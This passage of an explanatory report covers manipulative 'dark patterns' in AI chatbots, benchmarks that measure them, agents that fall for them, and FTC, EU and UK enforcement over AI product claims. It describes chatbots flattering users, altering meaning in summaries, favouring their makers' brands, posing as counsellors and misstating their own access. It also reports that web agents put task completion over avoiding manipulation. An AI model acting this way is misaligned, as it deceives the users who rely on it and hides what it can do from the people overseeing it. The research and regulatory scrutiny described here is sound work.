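Everyone who took the mild version of that survey saw the same screens, so a critic can print them out and point to the trick. A chatbot writes each reply in response to what one user has just said, so the next user may see something else. Misleading replies are also mixed in with useful ones. If a user asks the inbox assistant whether it can send mail, the answer is generated text and may not match what the account's credentials allow.

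The tactic can also be personal. A chatbot that has learned a user is worried about a medical test can offer to explain the results if they share the report. The offer may be helpful, but it comes when the user is less inclined to think about privacy.

Shi and colleagues explain how such behavior can emerge without anyone planning it. Developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, partly on judgments of which replies seem helpful. Those judgments tend to favor agreement and confidence, so training can make a model flatter people and sound certain when it is wrong. But Joshi and colleagues point out that dark patterns differ between platforms, which suggests that companies' choices also affect how often they occur.

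### DarkBench

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how readily chatbots produce dark patterns. They wrote prompts meant to provoke six of these patterns and had language models generate more in the same style, for a total of 660. They collected one answer to each prompt from each of 14 models. Three of those models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged whether each answer showed the pattern its prompt targeted. Human experts reviewed samples of the judgments.

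| Category | What counted | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting or summarizing it | 79% | 52% (GPT-4o), 94% (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro) |
| User retention | Trying to build a friendship with the user | 77% | 41% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 97% (Llama 3 70B) |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content such as misinformation | 55% | 15% (Claude 3 Opus), 86% (Mistral 7B) |
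| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% | 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 76% (Mixtral 8x7B) |
| Brand bias | Making the maker or its products look better | 29% | 1% (Mistral 7B), 64% (GPT-4) |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 1% (Claude 3 Opus), 32% (Mistral 7B) |

The overall average was 48 percent, but Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to elicit dark patterns, so this figure doesn't show how common they are in ordinary conversations. They also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and those instructions could raise or lower the rates. Harmful generation fits poorly among the dark patterns, since a chatbot that helps a user write misinformation is doing what the user asked. Leaving it out lowers the average only slightly, to 47 percent.

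Sneaking and brand bias matter most for a product's stated role. A user who asks the inbox assistant to shorten a reply expects the same message in fewer words, and may not notice that "I can't come" has become "I'll try to come". The benchmark records what models write but not why, so it can't show that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", as Kran and colleagues conclude. A model might praise ChatGPT because its training text mentions ChatGPT often.

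The judging isn't fully independent either. Gemini rated Gemini models' answers as less biased toward their own brand than the other two judges did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both a judge and the model with the lowest overall rate. Using three judges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

#### Newer tests

The 14 models came out between 2022 and 2024, and their makers have since released several generations of successors, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. A newer benchmark, ImpactBench, simulates multi-turn conversations and assesses outcomes for people as well as the model's responses. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe it as an extension of this kind of testing.

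Other recent benchmarks instead test whether dark patterns work on agents. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), a web agent built on GPT-4o completed 99 percent of tasks on clean pages, but on pages with dark patterns it did what the designer intended 79 percent of the time. The five agents in *SusBench* fell for much the same dark patterns as the human participants, including preselected options and hidden information. Tang and colleagues found that agents often missed the manipulation and, even when they mentioned it in their written reasoning, tended to put finishing the task first.

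A user may also misunderstand a product's access because an agent set it up. An agent installing the inbox assistant for its owner may accept the bundled permissions and keep the defaults, and the owner will never have seen the screen. In Tang and colleagues' study, having a person watch the agent helped it avoid dark patterns, but watching was mentally demanding and narrowed people's attention.

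### What people notice and whom they blame

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario had two replies to the same request, one with a manipulative tactic and one without. The researchers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without saying which reply used the tactic.

Thirty-one of the 34 participants noticed when a chatbot inserted product recommendations into advice about sleep, and 29 noticed when one posed as a licensed counselor. Only 19 noticed padding that prolonged the conversation, and 17 noticed excessive flattery. People tended to miss tactics that resembled normal chatbot behavior, especially if they were concentrating on the task. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were not consistently better at noticing the tactics.

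The overall recognition rate is unclear. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognized the tactic in 310 of 374 cases (83 percent), but also that the average person recognized about 7.5 of the 11 tactics (68 percent). The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the tactic. For flattery, the paper gives 17 people in one place and 25 in another.

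When participants recognized a tactic, they still preferred the manipulative reply 18 percent of the time. One described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Only one person out of 31 felt that way about the product recommendations.

Participants also disagreed about whom to blame. For the fake counselor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot supplied what looked like invented references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. In the flattery case, 6 held users responsible for believing it. A company may therefore escape some blame when a misleading claim looks like a malfunction, even though it chose how to train and sell the chatbot.

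#### Whether warnings during a conversation help

A tactic is easier to see when comparing two replies side by side than when using the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested 150 American adults in live conversations with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The participants planned a trip to Paris and did research for a presentation, and the chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies. In one of those replies, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than another nearby.

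Some participants had help from an animated dog controlled by a separate AI system. The dog either briefed them on dark patterns beforehand or barked and showed a warning when the system detected one. The researchers measured how often participants went along with the chatbot's steering.

| Help (30 people each) | Followed the steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% |
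| Warning during the chat, which the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference compared with no help. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got this warning. The researchers had expected the warning that asked for a written reply to work best, but it didn't. The two warning groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that asking for a reply makes a warning worse.

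Participants could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80 percent of them never flagged a manipulative one. The warnings did not change this. People who had just dismissed a warning may have seen no point in reporting the same message. Or the barking may have made them more cautious in general without teaching them to recognize dark patterns, in which case they might turn down good suggestions too.

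In the dismissable version, the reported error rates imply that the dog gave about 13 warnings in 28 replies, about 4 of them on replies where the researchers had not scripted a tactic. People might put up with that for half an hour, but repeated warnings tend to lose their effect, and someone using an inbox assistant every day would probably switch the dog off.

### Whether a friendly manner is deceptive

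Some of the behavior on these lists looks like ordinary good service. When Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture, both chatbots asked for the room's dimensions and the user's budget. The report presents this as a dark pattern that draws out personal information, but a good human decorator would ask the same questions. One scripted tactic in the Watchdog experiment was to encourage people to indulge in high-calorie food on vacation. Leszczyńska avoids the term "dark patterns" in *Public Perception and Unfair Trade Practices in the Digital Era* because it carries a moral judgment.

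Joshi and colleagues accept that follow-up questions can be helpful and that some patterns are fine with the right safeguards. Kran and colleagues, who count humanlike behavior as a dark pattern, also cite studies in which humanlike chatbots comforted people and reduced loneliness. But people who know a chatbot is a machine can still be influenced by its manner. Hiniker and co-authors (2026) argue that people automatically treat humanlike interfaces as they would someone they were getting to know.

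A narrower test works better than a list for judging a product's stated role. A design fails if it gives users a false belief that affects what access they grant or how far they rely on the product. The inbox assistant's cheerful greeting passes. Meta AI's promise of secrecy fails because someone might reveal things they would otherwise have kept from the company. The companion app Replika's promise of "a companion that truly cares" is harder to judge. Many users will take it figuratively, but someone in a crisis may rely on the app because of it.

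By this test, DarkBench's user retention category mixes harmless warmth with real deception, so its 77 percent figure isn't a rate of misleading behavior. The test also doesn't flag some harmful designs, such as a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking all night even though that person knows exactly what it is. Such designs may well need fixing, but a more accurate product description wouldn't fix them.

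### The Amazon Prime settlement

Regulators have already acted against dark patterns on ordinary screens. The FTC accused Amazon of using them to enroll people in Prime, its paid membership program, and of deliberately complicating cancellation (Alston & Bird, 2025). The cancellation process was known as "Iliad". Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that employees had described their subscription tactics as "a bit of a shady world", and that one internal comment called unwanted enrollments "an unspoken cancer".

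The case went to a jury trial in September 2025, and Amazon settled within days for $2.5 billion. According to the FTC, this included $1 billion in penalties and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime and can no longer use one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must explain the main terms before people enroll and make cancelling about as easy as joining. Consumers' Checkbook's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion in Historic FTC Settlement* notes that the company admitted no wrongdoing, and a spokesman told Smith (2025) of Fortune that it had "always followed the law".

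The FTC's settlement with Amazon over Prime enrollment and cancellation shows that the agency will pursue a company over how its screens work together, and can win changes as specific as the wording of a button. An AI company that sells subscriptions through similar screens should expect similar treatment. The court had also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

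The case establishes much less about hidden permissions. There was no verdict, and the settlement binds only Amazon and the two executives who were also defendants. The main statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, concerns charging people online, so it would not cover a free inbox assistant that quietly gains the ability to send mail. The FTC would have to rely on its general power over deceptive practices.

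Proof would also be harder to find. Amazon showed the same screens to large numbers of customers, and its employees had written about them. A chatbot might tell one user that it can't send mail, in words that no designer chose and that it never uses again. The best evidence would probably be the conversation logs, which the company holds.

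## How regulators test claims about what an AI product can do

The FTC's general power over deceptive practices comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without defining them. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out the test for deception that it still uses. The test applies to AI products too, and a poor product can pass it if the seller describes the product honestly.

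### The three elements of deception

The FTC must first identify a claim, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead, but it doesn't have to show that anyone has been misled. A claim is *express* if the advertisement states it and *implied* if people infer it from the advertisement as a whole. The FTC can often identify an implied claim by reading the advertisement. When the meaning is less clear, it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable people understand the advertisement that way. An omission counts if the missing information would have prevented a false belief, but sellers don't have to mention every fact a buyer might find useful.

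Next, the FTC looks at the claim as a reasonable consumer would. Its example of an unreasonable reading is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Sellers may use some *puffery*, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. But the FTC rejected that defense for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase appeared among other inflated claims and made them more believable.

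Finally, the claim or omission must be *material*, meaning it is likely to affect what people choose or how they use the product. The FTC presumes this is true of express claims and of claims about central matters such as a product's purpose, safety or effectiveness.

Under this test, the name "Inbox Assistant" is probably safe by itself, like the pastry's. The documentation's statement that the assistant "cannot send mail" is a false express claim that would persuade some people to connect an account they would otherwise have kept private. The advertisement, "Your replies, drafted", is harder to judge because the product does draft replies. The FTC would have to argue that a reasonable buyer would think the product only drafts, and so would be misled by the failure to mention sending and deleting. It could presume that the omission was material if the maker knew, or should have known, that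 customers needed this information to evaluate the product. The deception test can therefore apply, at least in principle, when a product's stated role leaves out some of what it does.

### Evidence before the advertisement

A seller can break the law by making a claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim turns out to be true. Under the FTC's policy on *substantiation*, anyone who makes an objective claim about a product implies that they have a reasonable basis for it, and they must have that basis before the advertisement runs. How much evidence they need depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider reasonable. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. Gathering evidence afterwards doesn't excuse the seller, although the FTC will often decline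 to sue if that evidence shows the claim was true.

Substantiation matters a lot for AI products because their performance varies so much with the task. To prove that a product does a job badly, the FTC might have to design its own benchmark and defend it in court. Asking the company what evidence it had for its claim is much easier.

The same factors suggest that some claims take much more work to support than others. To advertise that the inbox assistant saves people an hour a day, its maker would need a study of real users. To support the claim that it "cannot send mail", the maker would only have to look up what the product's credentials allow. Because that check takes almost no effort and a mistake could be serious, the maker would have little excuse for skipping it.

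### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions, at one time for $36 every two months, to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* quotes advertisements that promised "ironclad" demand letters tailored to the customer's case. The company's website also credited the Los Angeles Times with a quotation that compared the robot favorably with human lawyers, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a part of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

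The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's service collected very little information. Someone who wanted to sue for assault typed a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply about profile settings whatever the person wrote. The service produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that failing to settle could be costly. DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers to check their quality.

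The FTC read "robot lawyer", together with the promises around it, as a claim that the service "operates like a human lawyer" by applying the law to each customer's situation and spotting complications such as filing deadlines. DoNotPay's detailed promises would have weakened any argument that nobody takes "robot lawyer" literally, as detailed promises had for the antenna. The claim was clearly material because people might use the service in place of a lawyer.

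The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's claim comparing its chatbot to a lawyer was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for it. Because the FTC could rely on the lack of evidence, it didn't need to measure how far the chatbot fell short of a lawyer. It alleged outright that two other claims were false. DoNotPay had said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, and it had advertised features that subscribers couldn't get.

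No court ruled on the allegations, because DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying them. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, about the price of 900 one-year subscriptions at $36 every two months. The company also had to email people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement.

The order prohibits DoNotPay from claiming that any of its online services performs like a human lawyer, or like a professional in another field such as accounting, medicine or psychology, unless the company has good evidence when it makes the claim. That evidence must come from tests or other research that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods the profession accepts. The company must keep any evidence for and against a claim for five years after it last makes the claim.

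DoNotPay may still sell the same chatbot under a more modest description. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had asked for warnings about inaccurate advice, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked for audits before and after release. The FTC declined both requests in its replies, published as *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. The ban is a sensible remedy for an overstated role, since customers who no longer expect a lawyer can take other precautions. It would work less well for an agent with undisclosed access, because the agent would still be connected to existing users' accounts after the advertisement changed.

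### Air AI, Cox Media and Nate

Air AI claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer-service representatives. The FTC sued the company in August 2025, alleging that customers, many of them small business owners, had lost as much as $250,000. Most of the allegations were that Air AI had promised large earnings that often didn't appear and refunds that it rarely paid. The FTC also accused the company of misrepresenting how well its services worked, but the agency's announcement doesn't describe any test of whether the software could do a representative's job. The case is therefore a poor guide to how the FTC would judge a claim that software can replace an employee.

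Air AI's operators agreed to a settlement with an $18 million judgment. The FTC suspended all but $50,000 of it because they couldn't pay. The proposed order would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without evidence. It takes effect once a federal judge in Arizona signs it.

Cox Media Group and two marketing firms sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening". According to the FTC, they claimed that it picked up relevant conversations through people's smart devices with those people's consent, but the service used no voice data and nobody had opted in. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, adds that the companies were allegedly reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

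The companies settled, and the FTC made the orders final on August 27, 2026 (MLex, 2026). Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The money is meant to help customers recover some of what they spent, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). The orders also prohibit false claims about the service's features, its use of voice data, and whether people consented.

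Cox's product was less intrusive than its description, which is unusual. But the FTC said the companies would have broken the law if the product had worked as advertised (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims*, 2026).

The Nate case was criminal, and the alleged victims were investors. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed the app's purchases, when the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero and workers overseas placed the orders. To convict him, prosecutors would have to prove the indictment's allegations to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The possible penalties include prison, which the FTC cannot seek.

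The allegations against Cox and Nate concern how their products worked, which is easier to prove than how well they worked. A company's own records should show whether its software received recordings and whether people typed in the orders. They should also show what permissions an agent had.

### Rytr and the retreat from policing capabilities

In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, was giving its users the means to deceive people. The assistant had a feature for generating testimonials and reviews, which could produce large numbers of reviews without regard to their accuracy. The FTC also called the service *unfair*, a separate ground under Section 5 for practices that cause substantial harm which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. It did not accuse Rytr of misdescribing its product. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer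 any service for writing reviews.

On December 22, 2025, the FTC set that order aside. Inside Privacy describes this as the agency's first action to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of past FTC orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The decision came from Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans and then the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

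The FTC concluded that its complaint against Rytr hadn't described a violation. The complaint didn't allege that Rytr had written deceptive reviews, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that the company had reason to know its users would break the law. Ferguson had dissented from the original case, warning that it could turn "honest innovators into lawbreakers". Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that condemning a technology because of possible misuse was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty", according to Alston & Bird.

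There is also an argument for the original order. Someone misled by a fake review can't tell which tool wrote it, and regulators can't pursue every user who posts one, so it is far easier to stop the tool. But the same tool can help a satisfied customer write an honest review. Whether a ban is justified depends largely on how many people use the feature honestly, which can't be determined from a complaint about what the tool could produce.

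DiResta describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC pursues false statements about AI products but does less about what the products can do. Pursuing false statements has had support from both parties. All five commissioners, including Ferguson, approved the DoNotPay order (FTC, 2025). When the agency dropped the Rytr order, it said it would still act against companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI" (quoted by Wiggin and Dana).

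Suppose the maker of an AI inbox assistant discloses that the assistant can permanently delete mail, although it never needs to. The description would be accurate, so a deception case would fail, and the FTC would have to argue that the needless access was unfair. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will now want evidence of consumer harm before it argues this. The FTC would therefore probably have to wait until a user had lost mail.

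### The 2026 proposal on hidden objectives

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader view of what AI companies claim about their products. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns companies that steer a system's answers toward goals its users don't know about. The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems are designed to give the best output the technology allows. On this view, people therefore expect answers that serve their requests, and a company deceives them if it secretly designs the system to serve something else.

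Under the proposal, a company could deceive people by misrepresenting how often its system gives wrong answers, though wrong answers are not deceptive in themselves. A company could avoid liability by explaining its system's different priorities clearly and prominently enough to change what users expect.

The proposal also has a political purpose. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example and argues that federal law overrides the act where the two conflict. The FTC voted 2-0 to publish the proposal.

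Supporters of the proposed policy statement start from how much people depend on AI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' comment, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), points out that people use AI systems for financial, legal and medical questions, and treats the systems' integrity as a consumer protection issue. Someone who asks about a loan would surely want to know if the system had instructions to favor one bank.

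The most detailed criticism comes from Sayyed (2026), a former director of the FTC's policy planning office. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed agrees with the agency that hidden steering can deceive people and that a company's motive is no defense, but argues that the proposal skips steps in the FTC's own test. The proposal infers one promise for the whole industry from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed considers puffery. Sayyed argues that the agency would need surveys or similar evidence for each company to show that people take such slogans as promises.

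The proposal cites a figure showing that users accept more than 90 percent of AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show reliance but doesn't show what people believe about how companies train their systems. People may well expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples of deceptive steering mostly involve aims such as equity and avoiding discrimination, while it exempts some refusals and cybersecurity limits that also frustrate users and are not disclosed. If undisclosed aims mislead people, they should do so whatever the aims are, unless evidence shows that people expect some aims and not others. Sayyed warns that the imbalance could also bring a First Amendment challenge, because the government would appear to favor some viewpoints in what AI systems write.

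Consumer groups oppose overriding state law. EPIC (2026) argues that a company doesn't deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law, and that the FTC has no authority to override such laws. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Sayyed adds that the FTC's own reasoning removes the supposed conflict, since a company could follow Colorado's law and tell its users that it does.

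The general principle seems right, and it would apply to an inbox assistant that quietly recommends its maker's calendar. The argument that every AI company's slogans imply the same promise is much weaker. Sayyed suggests limiting the policy to things people can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or avoided data it wasn't supposed to use. That version would suit agents better than the FTC's own, because "ask before sending" is a stated constraint, and people can check the product's logs to see whether the agent followed it.

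Public comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the statement was still a proposal when DiResta wrote on August 19. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC intends to enforce the law, and courts would not have to follow it.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly prohibits misleading statements and omissions that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Courts and regulators can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company has none. The directive covers conduct after a sale as well as before it, so a company that updated its inbox assistant to send emails could be liable for leaving the old description in place.

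The UK has kept much the same rules since leaving the EU, and its advertising code requires companies to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. UK penalties can be much larger than those in the FTC's AI cases. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

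The EU and UK consumer rules protect individuals acting outside their work. The FTC also counts small businesses as consumers, which allowed it to bring the Air AI and Cox cases. In the EU and UK, small businesses like those companies' customers would have to rely on separate rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

### What these cases leave uncovered

Enforcement is slow, but an agent with access to a mailbox can do damage in minutes. The State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021, and two months later the company's chief executive promised to stop calling the product the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC found the phrase still in use on both major app stores in November 2023 and issued its order more than a year later. Air AI had allegedly been misleading customers for two and a half years before the FTC sued.

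These settlements also set little legal precedent. Like Amazon's settlement over Prime, they bind only the parties, and no judge decided whether the FTC's theory was right. They have some wider effect because other companies read the complaints to see what the agency objects to. But a later commission can cancel even a final order, as happened with Rytr.

The biggest limitation of these cases, when applied to agents, is that nearly all of them concern overstatement. DoNotPay, Air AI, Cox and Nate allegedly sold products that did less than the companies claimed, or used human labor to do it. None of the cases involved an agent that could do more than its description stated. This may be partly because customers who pay for a lawyer and get a half-page letter know they have something to complain about, while people can't report a capability they don't know exists, such as an inbox assistant's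 ability to delete mail.

Regulators have dealt with understatement before, though. Brightest Flashlight, a free phone app, worked as a flashlight, but in 2013 its maker settled FTC charges that it had failed to tell users the app was also sending their location and device identifiers to advertising networks. The case doesn't establish whether companies must disclose a permission that an agent may hold for years without using, because the flashlight app was already sending the data.

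One of the FTC's policies could make it wrongly reluctant to pursue such cases. The agency is more cautious about suing over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy for customers to evaluate, since a seller who disappoints people will lose their business. Sayyed thinks the agency should take this into account for general-purpose AI. That caution makes sense for the quality of a chatbot's drafts, but not for permissions, which people can't learn about by using the product.

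If the FTC brought a case about an agent's hidden authority, a false statement such as "cannot send mail" would be the easiest place to start. A case based on the word "assistant" or on what an advertisement left out would need evidence of what people inferred, which a survey of a few hundred people who had seen the advertisement could provide cheaply.

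## Whether a disclaimer can correct a misleading name or persona

A company accused of misleading its customers often replies that it told them the truth somewhere else. The maker of the inbox assistant could argue that its terms of service mention sending and deleting mail, so nobody who read that line would have been misled. But few customers read terms of service, and a regulator will want to know what the customers who didn't read them believed.

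### Net impression

US regulators and courts judge an advertisement by its *net impression*, the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from the name, the advertisement and the small print together. An advertisement that creates a false net impression is deceptive even if every sentence in it is literally true. A disclaimer therefore helps only as far as people notice it, understand it and believe it over the rest of what they see.

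A federal appeals court applied this rule in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006). The defendants mailed checks, usually for $3.50, attached to what looked like an invoice. Under terms in the small print, anyone who cashed the check agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. The defendants billed about 225,000 people and small businesses, and fewer than 1 percent of them ever logged on. The court ruled the mailing deceptive even though the small print was accurate. The login figure was strong evidence of deception, because people who know they are paying for internet access tend to use it.

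The FTC explains in *.com Disclosures* (2013), its guidance for online advertisers, that small print may qualify a claim but not contradict it. If a seller advertises a laptop as having ten hours of battery life, a note that this assumes a dimmed screen qualifies the claim. If the seller advertises the laptop as free, a note giving its price contradicts the claim, and the seller has to change the advertisement.

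The inbox assistant could probably keep the phrase "Your replies, drafted" if it appeared with an equally visible line reading "It can also send them if you turn on automatic replies". A footnote listing when the assistant sends mail could not correct the documentation's statement that it "cannot send mail", because the footnote would contradict the statement.

A misleading name is especially hard to correct with a disclaimer. A customer sees "Inbox Assistant" every time they open the app, but may see the terms of service once or never. A name is also short, so people guess the details of what the product does, and the maker can't be sure which wrong guesses the disclaimer needs to correct.

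Tesla and Character.AI both relied on disclaimers. California acted against Tesla and Pennsylvania acted against Character.AI under state laws, not the FTC Act, but both disputes involve a prominent claim with a correction elsewhere.

### Tesla's names and the levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
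|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and take over when necessary |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, while those conditions last |
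| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The most important step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the person to the system. The levels don't measure skill, so a system that handled nearly every trip well would still be at Level 2 if it needed a person to catch its mistakes.

Tesla began using the name "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Both products were Level 2 systems. Full Self-Driving was an extra that cost as much as $15,000, according to a buyers' lawsuit, *Class Action Complaint* (2026).

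Tesla did publish warnings. F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers, quotes a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". Owners also had to accept several waivers before turning the system on. According to Auto Dealer Today, Tesla disclosed that Full Self-Driving could not recognize or respond to things such as emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris or bad weather.

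The disclaimer lists the limitations fairly thoroughly, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "full". California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, maintained that the disclaimer was not enough.

### The judge's reasoning

The California DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2021. Tesla argued that its many disclosures prevented the names from misleading anyone, and that "capability" referred to what the cars would do in the future, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about both names for years without objecting, and that the First Amendment protected them. In June 2024, an administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate, refused to dismiss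 the case. The hearing took place in July 2025.

The judge considered Tesla's advertising and surveys of people who had seen it, and treated the two names differently. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, a report from a news site openly critical of Tesla, explains that the judge did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false. Tesla had long maintained that the word refers to an airplane's autopilot, which handles much of the flying but still needs a pilot. That describes airplanes fairly, but the IIHS survey of system names suggests that many drivers don't read the word that way. The judge decided that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot didn't need their constant attention, and placed the name in a tradition of using "ambiguity to mislead consumers while maintaining some level of deniability".

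The judge found that the name "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. That was harder to accept because Tesla's website also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla called this a statement of future intent, but the judge pointed out that it was in the present tense.

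Tesla said in a video on its website that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. A driver who believes this may treat a warning to supervise the car as a formality, even though the warning is accurate.

Tesla's two product names fit the rule that a disclaimer can qualify a claim but not contradict it. A clear and prominent warning might have clarified which meaning of "Autopilot" Tesla intended, but no warning could have made "Full Self-Driving" true of a car that needed a driver's supervision.

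### The penalty and what Tesla changed

The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California. Electrek reports that the judge decided against ordering Tesla to repay customers, because the case hadn't established a measurable financial loss.

In December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license, so Tesla could keep manufacturing. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended for 30 days.

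Tesla had already renamed the more expensive product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on February 17 the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not impose a suspension. Tesla also sued the DMV to overturn the ruling, according to a post on longform.social.

It is a little odd that Tesla had to drop the name the judge called ambiguous but kept, with one word added, the name the judge called plainly false. Strictly speaking, "supervised" contradicts "full self-driving" just as the old small print did. The best argument for the new name is practical, because anyone who reads it in full also reads the correction and learns what drivers have to do. That doesn't establish whether drivers supervise more carefully as a result. In October 2026, Claims Journal published a report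 headlined "Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators".

The remedy also mostly reaches future customers. Neither of the DMV's announcements mentions a duty to write to existing owners, whereas the FTC made DoNotPay email its former subscribers. Someone who bought a car in 2021 because of the old wording could still have the same expectations.

### Why buyers could not sue as a class

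In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $3,000 for Full Self-Driving and $5,000 for a package called Enhanced Autopilot. He later sued and asked to represent other California buyers in a *class action*, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover a few thousand dollars, so losing class status usually ends most of the claims in practice.

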